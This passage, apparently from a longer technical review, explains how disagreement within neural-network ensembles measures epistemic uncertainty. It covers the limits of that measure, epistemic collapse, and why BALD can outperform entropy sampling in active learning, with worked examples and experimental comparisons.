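Members built to the same design also share its limits. If no network of a given size can represent the true probabilities, every member falls short in a similar way, and their disagreement does not reveal this shared error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the two parts by subtracting the loss that noise makes unavoidable from the average member's loss. The remainder is the avoidable loss, which better knowledge could remove. Combining the members lowers the loss by an amount that reflects their disagreement, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this reduction the visible part. Comparing the members cannot reveal the avoidable loss that the ensemble still has. Suppose the average member has a loss of 1.00, the ensemble 0.97 and a perfect model 0.80. Disagreement then accounts for 0.03 of the avoidable loss of 0.20, or 15%.

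Members can also agree because they have all learned to predict the same average. Young constructed a problem with a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. At one input, the labels are coin flips independent of the bit, and at a second, the label equals the bit 90% of the time. All the available examples come from the first input. If an ensemble sampled the posterior correctly, half its members would predict 0.9 at the second input and half would predict 0.1, giving a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Young instead considered networks trained across many versions of the problem. Predicting 0.5 then gives the lowest average loss, so every network converges to it. Converted to bits, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 early in training to 0.0005 at the end, although the true epistemic uncertainty had not changed.

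This result applies to predictors trained across many tasks. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained once on one data set, is closer to the linear model, and Young expects practical ensembles to lie between the two. Andreas Kirsch (2021) had raised a similar worry about ordinary classifiers in an informal note. If each member becomes better at recognising unfamiliar inputs and assigns every class equal probability on them, the members agree on those inputs, and their disagreement no longer helps to identify them.

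Shared structure had a similar effect in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026). Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items and smooth information across neighbouring ones. Independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Errors grew when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, yet the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%. On one data set, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty achieved a better log loss, which suggests that the members' agreement was unwarranted.

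### What a handful of members leaves out

A small ensemble underestimates mutual information on average, even when its members are perfect samples from the correct posterior. The estimate is the members' average Kullback–Leibler divergence from their own mean, which is closer to them than the true posterior mean is. Christensen and colleagues show that the expected shortfall is exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ensemble's mean from the true posterior mean.

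In Young's hidden bit example, half the posterior predicts 0.9 and half predicts 0.1, so the correct value for the disagreement is 0.53 bits. An ensemble of two has an even chance of drawing both members from the same half, in which case its estimate is zero. Otherwise its estimate is the full 0.53 bits, so the average is 0.27. The average rises to 0.43 bits with five members and 0.48 with ten.

Wimmer and colleagues point out that the computation needed for training usually limits deep ensembles to between five and ten members, so they undersample regions of low probability. If one plausible model in ten predicts something different from the rest, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of including no such model. Averaging over a large pool hides this kind of error, but a learner that labels the few highest-scoring examples depends on the individual scores.

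Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for ensemble size by multiplying the disagreement by M/(M − 1), as in the usual formula for a sample variance. This is approximately right when the members' predictions are close together. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one member at a time:

corrected value = M × (estimate from all M) − (M − 1) × (average estimate from M − 1).

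If the bias is roughly b/M for some constant b, it contributes b to each of the two terms, so it cancels. The calculation uses existing predictions.

For the earlier input B, with members at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the correction raises the mutual information from 0.425 to 0.518 bits. For input C, where one member at 0.10 opposed four confident ones, it raises it from 0.506 to 0.696. The jackknife therefore adds most where the estimate depends on a single member. Unlike multiplying every score by M/(M − 1), it can change the order of a pool. It also raises B's total uncertainty to 1.09 bits, although two classes allow at most 1. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction is approximate, especially when there are few members or when predictions are close to 0 or 1. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corrected averages stayed mostly flat as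 the ensemble grew, except when there were fewer members than classes.

The exception arises because having few members limits how large the mutual information can be. With four members, the measured disagreement on ImageNet cannot exceed 2 bits, although the 1,000 classes alone would allow almost 10.

Christensen and colleagues found a less obvious restriction, which rules out some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values when the aleatoric term is small. If that term is exactly 0, every member is certain of one class, and the ensemble amounts to a vote. With two classes, five members can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Any other value requires at least one unsure member, whose entropy adds to the aleatoric term. The addition is smallest when all the other members are certain. A single member choosing between two classes has an entropy of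 at most 1 bit, so it adds at most 1/M bits to the average over M members, or log(2)/M in natural logarithms. All the pairs ruled out by this restriction have an aleatoric term below that level. Christensen and colleagues proved the shape of the boundary for two classes and conjecture that it holds for more.

If four members are certain of class 1 and the fifth gives class 2 a probability of 0.1, the aleatoric term is 0.094 bits and the epistemic term is 0.048 bits. No other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has a lower aleatoric term. At this total, the aleatoric term is therefore always at least 1.9 times the epistemic term, whether or not the uncertainty comes from noise.

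Christensen and colleagues varied the number of ensemble members and the size of the networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on seven of the ten classes, and tested whether the uncertainty estimates could pick out images from the other three. Larger ensembles picked them out better, and epistemic uncertainty made up a larger share of their total uncertainty. Larger networks also did better, but the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest ones. The aleatoric term was often the better detector of the unfamiliar classes, the opposite of what the two terms' names imply.

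### Epistemic collapse

Ensemble members disagree less when the networks are larger, an effect known as epistemic collapse. This contradicts the common expectation that they would differ more, since a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested this expectation and the more basic one that disagreement falls as data accumulates. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, varied the layer width and the number of training examples, and repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout.

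On MNIST, more data reduced the disagreement, as expected, but so did wider layers. On CIFAR-10, disagreement dropped sharply for large networks with little data, where it should have been highest. This drop is the "hole" of the title. Ten networks of a more modern design, ResNet-18, behaved as expected only with 1,000 training images or more. Below that number, adding images increased their disagreement, and misclassified images had about the same epistemic uncertainty as correctly classified ones.

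Active learning usually begins in this situation, with a large network and few labels. The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed more about photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than about ordinary test images. For large networks trained on little data, disagreement distinguished the two worse than chance. Small networks with plenty of data failed in the same way, and the researchers could not explain why. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since larger networks were somewhat more accurate. Every network made the same number of passes through its training set, so those with little data also had fewer updates in which to diverge, which may have contributed to the problem.

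Kirsch proposed a mechanism in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, which is that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. Suppose half the models in a posterior predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. If each ensemble member is a single model, the mutual information between label and member is 0.53 bits and the average entropy is 0.47 bits. If each member is instead the average of ten models drawn from the posterior, the members cluster around 0.5, the mutual information falls to 0.05 bits, and the average entropy rises to 0.95 bits. The total is still 1 bit, since averaging inside each member moves the disagreement into the aleatoric term without adding any information about the outcome.

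Kirsch demonstrated this first with explicit ensembles of ensembles, in which ten sub-ensembles disagreed less as each one grew. Disagreement declined similarly as single networks became wider, from simple networks to modern image classifiers. Kirsch also split large networks into differing sub-models and recovered some of the missing disagreement. This is the most direct support for the idea, because it suggests the variety was still present inside the network. The evidence doesn't rule out other causes, and Christensen and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the confidence of larger networks, whose predictions fall in the region where the aleatoric term has to exceed the epistemic one.

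Some of the decline in disagreement may also be justified, because larger models make smaller errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both disagreement and the avoidable error it misses in language models, mostly using pairs of models of the same size. Across the families they studied, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by 17% to 37% and the missed error by 32% to 53%. The share of avoidable error that disagreement could reveal therefore grew with model size, but by how much is uncertain, because the calculation depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is for a perfect model. After an early phase, more training text hardly changed the disagreement, which is surprising because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the part that data removes.

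These language models had far more training data than the small networks for which Fellaji and Pennerath described the hole, so the two findings are compatible. Both imply that a fixed threshold for "high" epistemic uncertainty cannot carry over from one model size to another. A ranking within one ensemble is less affected because it uses only the order of the scores, but it does not help where unfamiliar inputs scored lower than familiar ones.

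### What larger and more diverse ensembles recover

Adding members corrects the errors that come from having few of them. The downward bias and the unattainable region both shrink roughly as 1/M, and rare models that disagree with the rest are more likely to appear. With unlimited members, the estimate would converge to the disagreement that the training procedure produces. It would still miss errors that all members share, and in Young's hidden-bit problem it would be near 0.

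An ensemble can reveal errors its members share only if the members differ in other ways. Training them independently also matters a great deal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a single model for part of the run, then continued training copies of it separately on differently ordered data. The later the copies separated, the less they disagreed. The fitted curve predicts that separating them halfway would remove about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models. Members with different designs or training data can in principle expose a mistake specific to one design. But if some members are worse models, part of the disagreement reflects their known weaknesses rather than a gap in the data.

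Another approach is to reward disagreement during training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similar predictions, which raised disagreement at every model size but made the individual members worse, cancelling most of the benefit to the ensemble. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, had more success with a training term they call conflictual loss. They argue that the hole comes from a poor approximation of the posterior and that mutual information itself is sound. With conflictual loss, disagreement fell with more data and rose with model size, as they think it should, and the loss did not harm accuracy or calibration. For labelling, such a term helps only if it pushes members apart mainly where examples are scarce. Extra disagreement elsewhere would direct the labelling budget to inputs that the data already settles.

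## The argument for labelling where models disagree

The case for labelling the examples on which an ensemble disagrees has four steps:

1. A label is worth what the learner can expect it to teach about the model, meaning about which parameters are right.
2. The expected fall in the entropy of the parameters measures how much it teaches.
3. This fall equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters.
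4. An ensemble's disagreement estimates that mutual information.

If all four steps hold, the learner should rank the pool by disagreement. Step 3 is a theorem. Steps 1 and 2 are choices about what to aim for and how to measure it. Step 4 depends on the quality of the ensemble, whose disagreement can shrink in large networks even where data is scarce.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) gave a less formal reason for their conjecture in favour of epistemic uncertainty. They argued that it makes sense to ask for labels in regions where labels can reduce uncertainty, and less sense where most of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

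People usually want accurate predictions from a classifier, not knowledge of its parameters, so step 1 needs a defence. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues give a practical one in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). They accept that most learners ultimately aim to perform well on test data. But estimating how much each candidate label would improve that performance takes a great deal of computation, and the learner may not know in advance which inputs it will face or how serious each kind of error will be. Knowledge of the parameters is useful whatever the later task is, although some of it may not affect the predictions that anyone needs.

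### Moving the calculation from parameters to labels

Write θ for the parameters and y for the unknown label of a candidate x. Steps 1 and 2 give x the score

H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)],

where H(θ) is the entropy of the current posterior and the second term is the average entropy of the posterior after the label arrives, with each possible label weighted by its predicted probability.

Computing this directly is impractical for most models. For each candidate and each possible label, the learner would have to update the posterior as if it had received that label, then measure the posterior's entropy. With 10,000 examples in the pool and ten classes, that means 100,000 updates to choose a single example. Estimates of the entropy from samples also tend to be biased for a neural network, whose posterior covers thousands or millions of weights. In a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many parameters,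 the entropy isn't well defined.

Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by rearranging the score:

H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)] = E[log₂(p(θ | y) / p(θ))] = E[log₂(p(y | θ) / p(y))] = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)].

The first and last equalities follow from the definition of entropy. The middle one follows from Bayes' rule, which gives p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y). The final expression is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition. Computing it requires only the current posterior and entropies over a label with a handful of possible values. A five-member ensemble can score the pool of 10,000 examples by running each member once on each example, with no retraining until a label arrives.

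Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. If only some of the parameters are of interest, the learner can average out the others before computing the entropies, so that a point doesn't score higher for being informative about them.

BALD still takes a shortcut by picking the best next example instead of the best set of examples. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier proofs that choosing greedily, one example at a time, can come close to the optimum.

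The score is also only an expectation, and a single label may be much more or much less informative. The earlier input C had members at 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.93 and 0.10, and a mutual information of 0.506 bits. Its label will be positive with probability 0.8, which mainly counts against the fifth member and lowers the entropy over members by 0.20 bits. If the label is negative, which has probability 0.2, the fifth member's probability of being right rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and the entropy falls by 1.72 bits. Most labels for inputs like C will therefore confirm what the majority of members predicted, and occasionally one will produce a large correction.

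### Coins with the same odds and different histories

A pool of coins, where labelling a coin means tossing it, shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose the learner initially considers every bias θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After a coin lands heads once and tails once, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density of 6θ(1 − θ), which is symmetric about 0.5. The learner therefore gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, and the entropy of that prediction is 1 bit.

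The average entropy over the posterior is, in natural logarithms,

−2 ∫ 6θ²(1 − θ) ln θ dθ = 12 (1/9 − 1/16) = 7/12,

where the factor of 2 arises because heads and tails contribute equally. Dividing by ln 2 converts 7/12 to 0.842 bits. The next toss therefore carries 1 − 0.842 = 0.158 bits of information about the bias. Working from the parameters instead gives the same answer, as it must. The entropy of the posterior is −0.180 bits now and will be −0.339 bits after another toss, whichever way the coin lands. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the difference matters here.)

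The same calculation for other histories gives:

| Tosses so far | Probability of heads | Entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 1 head | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 100 heads, 100 tails | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.9964 | 0.0036 |

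Four of the five coins have the same predicted probability and the same entropy, but tossing the one that has never been tossed gives almost 80 times as much information as tossing the one already tossed 200 times. A toss also changes the prediction more when the coin has been tossed fewer times. One more head moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 for the coin that has landed once each way, but only from 0.5 to 0.502 for the coin with 100 heads and 100 tails.

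An ensemble can reflect this difference if its members behave like samples from the posterior. For the coin with one head and one tail, the members' estimates would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 100 heads and 100 tails, the standard deviation would be 0.035, and the members would nearly agree.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same counts in their 2021 comparison of selection scores. They described the uncertainty as largely epistemic when a learner has seen one positive and one negative example of a kind, and as aleatoric when it has seen 100 of each. Their own measure of epistemic uncertainty uses plausibility instead of entropy. The plausibility of a candidate bias is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood that any bias achieves. A bias θ supports heads to the degree 2θ − 1 or its plausibility, whichever is smaller. The overall support for heads is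 the largest such value over all biases, and the learner computes the support for tails in the same way. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two overall supports, so it is high only if plausible models favour each class strongly.

This measure is 0.62 for one head and one tail, and 0.14 for 100 of each. The drop is much less steep than for mutual information, but the order is the same, so the case for preferring the coin with fewer tosses doesn't depend on measuring uncertainty in bits.

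### Where entropy sampling spends its labels

Suppose the pool contains the coin with 100 heads and 100 tails and the coin that has landed heads once. Entropy sampling tosses the first, because its entropy is 1 bit against 0.918 for the second, although a toss of the second would give 55 times as much information. It will almost certainly keep tossing the first coin and never toss the second. The first coin's entropy would drop below 0.918 bits only if its estimated probability of heads moved above 2/3 or below 1/3. That would require the new heads to exceed twice the new tails by more than 101, or the reverse, which practically never happens with a fair coin.

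In the naive Bayes example, with unlimited copies, the learner could keep choosing the same headline for ever. Most real pools contain each example only once, but the learner can still work through every example in a noisy region before moving on. If 1,000 headlines are so ambiguous that annotators would split evenly on them, entropy sampling can request labels for all 1,000.

BALD also uses some labels on noisy inputs, because it takes labels to establish that an input is noisy. For a coin that keeps landing heads and tails equally often, the mutual information after N tosses is roughly 0.72 / (N + 3) bits, so it takes about 70 tosses to fall below 0.01 bits. But the score does fall, so other inputs eventually score higher.

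Entropy also stays high at decision boundaries. When a two-class classifier's probabilities change smoothly, the predicted probability along its boundary is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, even after more data has established the boundary's position very precisely. If the classes overlap there, labels near the boundary remain close to coin flips, and further labels change the model very little.

Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula for Gaussian process classification that makes this easy to see. In their model, a hidden function f determines the probability of the positive class, which is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. The posterior for f at an input is approximately Gaussian, with some mean μ and variance σ². The BALD score is then approximately

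h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²),

where h is the entropy of a two-class prediction in bits and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The first term is all that entropy sampling uses.

On the boundary μ is 0, so the first term is 1 for any variance, and the BALD score reduces to 1 − C / √(σ² + C²). With a variance of 1, the score is 0.28 bits. With a variance of 0.01, where the learner is nearly certain of the value of f, it is 0.005 bits. An input some way off the boundary, in a region with little data, might have μ = 1 and σ² = 4. Its entropy is 0.91 bits, so entropy sampling ranks it below every input on the boundary. But its BALD score is 0.49 bits, about 100 times that of the boundary point with a variance of 0.01.

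To test for this weakness, Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial data set with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. As they expected, entropy sampling performed poorly on it, because it ignores the model's estimate of the noise. The result confirms the mechanism but does not show how common such blocks are in practice.

### From the design of experiments to query by committee

Statisticians had the central idea long before large neural networks existed. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to experiments, treating the unknown parameter as the transmitted signal and the data as what is received through a noisy channel. The value of an experiment is the information its data is expected to provide about the parameter, given a prior distribution expressing what the experimenter already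 knows. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Step 1 of the argument for BALD also assumes that the goal is to gain knowledge.

MacKay applied this approach to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He derived three criteria for choosing data, each measuring information about something different. All three assume that the learner's set of models includes the correct one, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". For example, the figure of 0.0036 bits after 200 coin tosses is right if the coin has a single fixed bias. If the bias depends on who tosses the coin, there may be much left to learn, but a learner whose models all assume a fixed bias will still compute 0.0036 bits.

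Also in 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* to measure a question's value by the disagreement among several trained models. They assumed that labels contain no noise, so each label rules out every model that contradicts it. The remaining models form the version space. A label provides the most information, 1 bit, when it is certain to rule out half of the version space.

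Such a question is hard to find because nobody can measure the size of the version space for most models. Seung and colleagues instead drew a committee of an even number of models at random from the version space and looked for an input that half of them classified as positive and half as negative. As the committee grows, these inputs come closer to splitting the version space in half.

Seung and colleagues' simplest example was the high–low game, in which the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each query tests whether a chosen number is higher or lower than the hidden one. If the queries are random, most soon fall outside the interval that could still contain the hidden number, and so add no information. After 20 random queries, the interval has an average width of 0.09, and a model drawn from the version space misclassifies about 3% of inputs. If every query instead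 halves the interval, 20 queries reduce the error to about 3 in 10 million. The results were similar for the perceptron, a simple classifier with a flat boundary. Its error fell exponentially with the number of examples when a committee chose them, but only in inverse proportion to that number when they were random.

The perceptron result relied on methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) supplied a proof in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. They analysed an algorithm that receives a stream of unlabelled examples. For each example, it draws a committee of two models at random from the version space and requests the label only if the two disagree. It stops after a long enough run of examples without a disagreement.

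Their guarantee requires each query to gain at least some fixed amount of information on average, whatever the earlier answers were. It also requires the class of models to have limited flexibility, measured by its VC dimension. Under these conditions, the number of unlabelled examples the algorithm uses grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target error. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each tenfold reduction in error adds about the same number of labels.

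The proof compares how fast random examples and queries add information. Random examples add less and less, because a learner that has seen many labels can already predict most of the new ones. The total information in m random examples grows only with the logarithm of m, while each query adds at least the fixed amount. The queries are a subset of those examples and cannot contain more information than the full set, so the gaps between queries must grow. A long gap means that two random models from the version space rarely disagree. If the true model is also a random draw from the prior, the chance of such a disagreement equals the chance that a randomly drawn model makes an error, so the error must be small.

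Freund and colleagues showed that the required minimum information gain per query exists for perceptrons when inputs and models are spread fairly evenly and a few initial labels have narrowed down the boundary's direction. In an idealised version of the problem, each query yields at least 0.67 bits of information on average, however many features the inputs have, while a random example yields almost none when there are many features.

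High information gain does not by itself guarantee low error, as Freund and colleagues show with two high–low games played at once. Each game has its own hidden number and receives half of all inputs. Halving the interval that contains either number gains one bit. A learner that maximises information could therefore spend all its questions on the first game, and its error would never fall below one in six. Twenty questions divided equally between the games would bring the error down to about 0.03%. The committee avoids this problem because it filters a random stream, in which both games keep appearing. A learner that searches a pool for the highest score could still neglect one game when scores are tied.

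The guarantee strongly supports querying informative examples instead of random ones, but it doesn't favour disagreement over entropy. Freund and colleagues assumed noiseless labels and left the noisy case open. They point out that without noise, the expected information gain of a query equals the entropy of the predicted label, so the two scores are identical in the setting their theorem covers.

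When labels are noisy, the original query by committee has the same weakness as entropy sampling, because it counts the members' votes and ignores their confidence. Suppose four members give the positive class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 for one input, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 for another. Both votes are tied two to two, but the mutual information is 0.0003 bits for the first input, where every member gives the two classes nearly equal probability, and 0.92 bits for the second. Houlsby and colleagues describe BALD with sampled models as query by committee with a probabilistic measure of disagreement. On their data set with the noisy block, committees that voted did poorly, as did entropy sampling.

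### When the two rankings agree

The mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the members' average entropy. If that average is the same for every input, both measures rank the pool in the same order. The standard example is regression with constant noise, where choosing the measurement with the highest predictive entropy, which statisticians call maximum entropy sampling, is the same as choosing the most informative one. Houlsby and colleagues note that the method was proposed for this setting and goes wrong when researchers apply it to classification or to regression with varying noise.

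Noise can also be equal across all inputs in classification. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 10% of examples, and each member is sure of the correct class but allows for these errors. Every member then predicts a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. Both scores rank inputs highest where the members are most evenly divided, and BALD's score is 0.47 bits lower for every input.

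The rankings also agree if labels are almost free of noise and the members make confident predictions, because the average entropy is then close to 0 for every input. More precisely, if no input has an average entropy above a, two inputs can change places only if their total uncertainties differ by less than a, so with an a of 0.05 bits, only near-ties could switch.

Houlsby and colleagues found that entropy sampling did as well as BALD on many of their real data sets, and inferred that those data sets were mostly noise-free. That is plausible, but similar performance can have other causes. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared selection by epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and entropy, and found that all three gave about the same accuracy for logistic regression, a model that assumes a linear boundary. Noise-free labels cannot explain why the aleatoric score did so well. Nguyen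 and colleagues suggest that the linear boundary settles after relatively few labels, so epistemic uncertainty soon disappears, "regardless of whether this certainty is warranted or not". All three scores then pick examples near the same line. MacKay's warning applies here, since the model's confidence in that line comes partly from its assumption that the boundary is linear.

The choice of score therefore matters most when noise varies a lot within the pool and the model is flexible enough to remain uncertain about some regions after it has learned others. When the texts are all clear-cut and differ only in how familiar they are to the model, the simpler score works almost as well.

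### When the class probability is the right score

The argument for disagreement applies when the purpose of a label is to improve the model, not when it is to find positives. Relevance sampling remains the better method for finding positives, because the expected number of positives among the chosen examples is the sum of their mean predictions, even if the labels are correlated. Disagreement between the members doesn't affect this sum. Input C, with a mean of 0.8, is therefore a better choice than A or B, which both have a mean of 0.5. This reasoning strictly holds only for the last round of a search, because in earlier rounds a label that improves the classifier may lead to more positives later.

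Class probabilities are also the right guide for deciding which predictions to withhold. A hospital might let a classifier handle the scans for which it gives one class a fairly high probability, and send the rest to a doctor. That choice depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong, not why. If an ensemble gives both classes a probability of 0.5, its estimated chance of error is one half, whether every member gives 0.5 or the members disagree and their predictions average to 0.5.

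Hofman and colleagues made this precise in their 2025 argument against using a single uncertainty measure for every task. They considered a classifier that answers the inputs it is least uncertain about first, and averaged its loss over every possible number of answers. An input early in the order counts towards nearly all of these averages, while the last input counts only when the classifier answers everything. The overall loss is therefore lowest when the classifier answers inputs in order of increasing expected loss. If the ensemble predicts with its mean, its estimate of this expected loss is the total uncertainty, measured with the same loss used to score the answers.

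For the earlier inputs A, B and C, the estimated chances of error are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Ordering them from lowest to highest total uncertainty puts C first and gives an average error of 0.32. Ordering them from lowest to highest mutual information puts A first and C last, and gives an average error of 0.47. A comes first because the members agree completely about it, even though they agree that its label can't be predicted.

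This optimum depends on how well the ensemble's probabilities reflect the actual errors, and Hofman and colleagues caution that poor estimates will make the ranking less reliable. A common test of uncertainty measures withholds the predictions with the highest epistemic uncertainty and checks how quickly the remaining errors decline. Hofman and colleagues also call this test somewhat questionable, because epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure what the learner could still find out, but the test scores it on how well it predicts mistakes, including those that no further data could prevent.

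## Experiments comparing the ways of choosing

If labels help most where an ensemble disagrees, a learner that ranks its pool by disagreement should need fewer labels than one that ranks it by entropy. Like Lewis and Gale, researchers usually test this on data sets that are already labelled, measuring accuracy on separate test examples after every round. They then plot accuracy against the number of labels to get a learning curve for each selection score.

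Learning curves depend partly on chance, because the starting examples and the network's initial weights differ from one run to the next. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an average over 1,000 runs is about 18 times as precise as an average over three. Many experimenters stop at three runs because neural networks take so long to train.

An epistemic score that beats random choice is useful, but many scores based on class probabilities alone also beat random choice. Only a comparison with entropy sampling, or something like it, can show that removing the aleatoric part improves the choice, and some experiments leave this comparison out.

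### Pools with noisy regions

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD, running on a Gaussian process classifier, with random choice, entropy sampling, voting committees of 2 and 100 models, and several other methods. They built three artificial data sets. One was the set with noisy points on the decision boundary, where entropy sampling and the committees did poorly. Another had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary. In the third, one class was scattered across separate islands that the learner had to find. The islands had no label noise, which in theory makes BALD and entropy sampling equivalent, and the two performed alike there, unlike on the noisy set.

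The advantage was smaller on real data. Houlsby and colleagues used eight classification data sets from the public UCI repository and three tasks of predicting which of two items someone would prefer. For the classification tasks, they counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance that labelling the whole pool would give. On average, every other method needed more. Entropy sampling and the committees came close, but each needed more labels than BALD in at least three quarters of the cases. The nearest competitor, which estimated future errors directly, needed a median of 1.4 extra labels. However, it had access to the test inputs, which BALD did not, and took far more computation.

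BALD's performance also depended on how well the learner approximated its posterior. Houlsby and colleagues checked this on a cancer data set, using long simulations as the standard. With the approximation used in their experiments, the selected example was about 7% less informative than the best one in the pool. With the cruder Laplace approximation, it was about 40% less informative. BALD also chose badly in the first few rounds of some tasks, possibly because the model's settings were fixed in advance and the model overfitted the little data it had. Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking the first few examples at random.

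Noise in real data can vary as much as artificial noise. Shields, Pizarro and Williams (2020), in *Towards Adaptive Benthic Habitat Mapping*, predicted whether the seabed off Tasmania was sand, rubble, patchy reef, reef or kelp. The input was a sonar depth map of a patch 42 metres square, and the label came from an underwater robot's photograph of an area about 1.5 metres across. A single patch can contain both reef and sand, so photographs from the same patch often have different labels. Even a classifier that always predicted the most common habitat in a patch would be right for only 74% of the photographs. The noise was greatest where reef meets sand.

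Shields and colleagues split the photographs from one dive into 100 consecutive segments. In each of 15 rounds, they used a Bayesian neural network to select five more segments for training, then tested it on a different dive. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was consistently higher with selection by epistemic uncertainty than with selection by aleatoric uncertainty or at random. The experiment supports selecting by epistemic uncertainty when data are noisy, but it did not include entropy sampling, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

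They also describe a case in which the epistemic score fails. Sand and rubble are both fairly flat, so their depth maps look similar. A network trained on only one of them is confident about the other, and the low disagreement makes the segments it most needs less likely to be chosen for labeling.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Most photographs in standard image collections have a clear label, so the theory predicts only a small difference between BALD and entropy sampling. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, made an early comparison of this kind on MNIST. They started with 20 labelled digits and added ten in each of 100 rounds, using Monte Carlo dropout in a small image network. The numbers of labels it needed, averaged over three runs, were:

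| Selection score | Computed from | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | Mean prediction | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | Disagreement | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy | Mean prediction | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | Disagreement | 230 | 695 |
| Random | Nothing | 255 | 835 |

To reach an error of 5%, BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice but only 6% fewer than entropy sampling. Least confidence, which Gal and colleagues call variation ratios, needed fewer labels than either BALD or entropy sampling, although it does not measure disagreement. BALD's advantage over entropy sampling was only two rounds of ten images, and three runs are too few to rely much on a difference that small.

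Apart from random choice, the worst-performing method also measured disagreement. It averages the standard deviation of each class's probability across the dropout runs over the ten classes. It needed only 25 fewer labels than random choice to reach 10% error. Measuring disagreement was not enough by itself, and the formula used to measure it made a larger difference than the choice between BALD and entropy.

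Dropout may also be a weak source of disagreement. According to the 2021 review *Ensemble deep learning*, Beluch and colleagues found in 2018 that ensembles worked significantly better for active learning than Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles also outperformed geometric methods, which choose examples by their positions relative to one another. This is a reason to use ensembles, but not necessarily to rank examples by epistemic uncertainty, because an ensemble also improves the mean prediction that entropy sampling uses.

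*Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) cites four studies, including the one by Beluch and colleagues, as cases where separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not necessarily improve selection. Two of the other three support this claim only partly. In the experiment by Gal and colleagues, BALD ranked between two scores based on class probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues reported promising results for the epistemic score in the 2019 paper that stated their conjecture.

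In *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles*, Chitta, Alvarez and Lesnikowski (2018) used eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and retrained every member from scratch in each round. Linander and colleagues describe the outcome as a null result, with epistemic uncertainty no longer the better criterion. They contrast it with the small, low-dimensional problems studied by Depeweg and colleagues, where selecting by epistemic uncertainty worked better than by total uncertainty.

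Linander and colleagues then tried to improve on both scores. They trained deep ensembles on 20 images from CIFAR-10 and added 50 more in each of 20 rounds. To compute their new score, they sorted a separate set of labelled images into a 16-by-16 grid by total and epistemic uncertainty. They used the ensemble's accuracy in each cell as the expected accuracy for unlabelled images that fell there, and selected the images with the lowest expected accuracy. This method consistently beat both BALD and entropy sampling, with a fully connected network and with a convolutional one. In the round they examined, the chosen images had neither the highest total nor the highest epistemic uncertainty.

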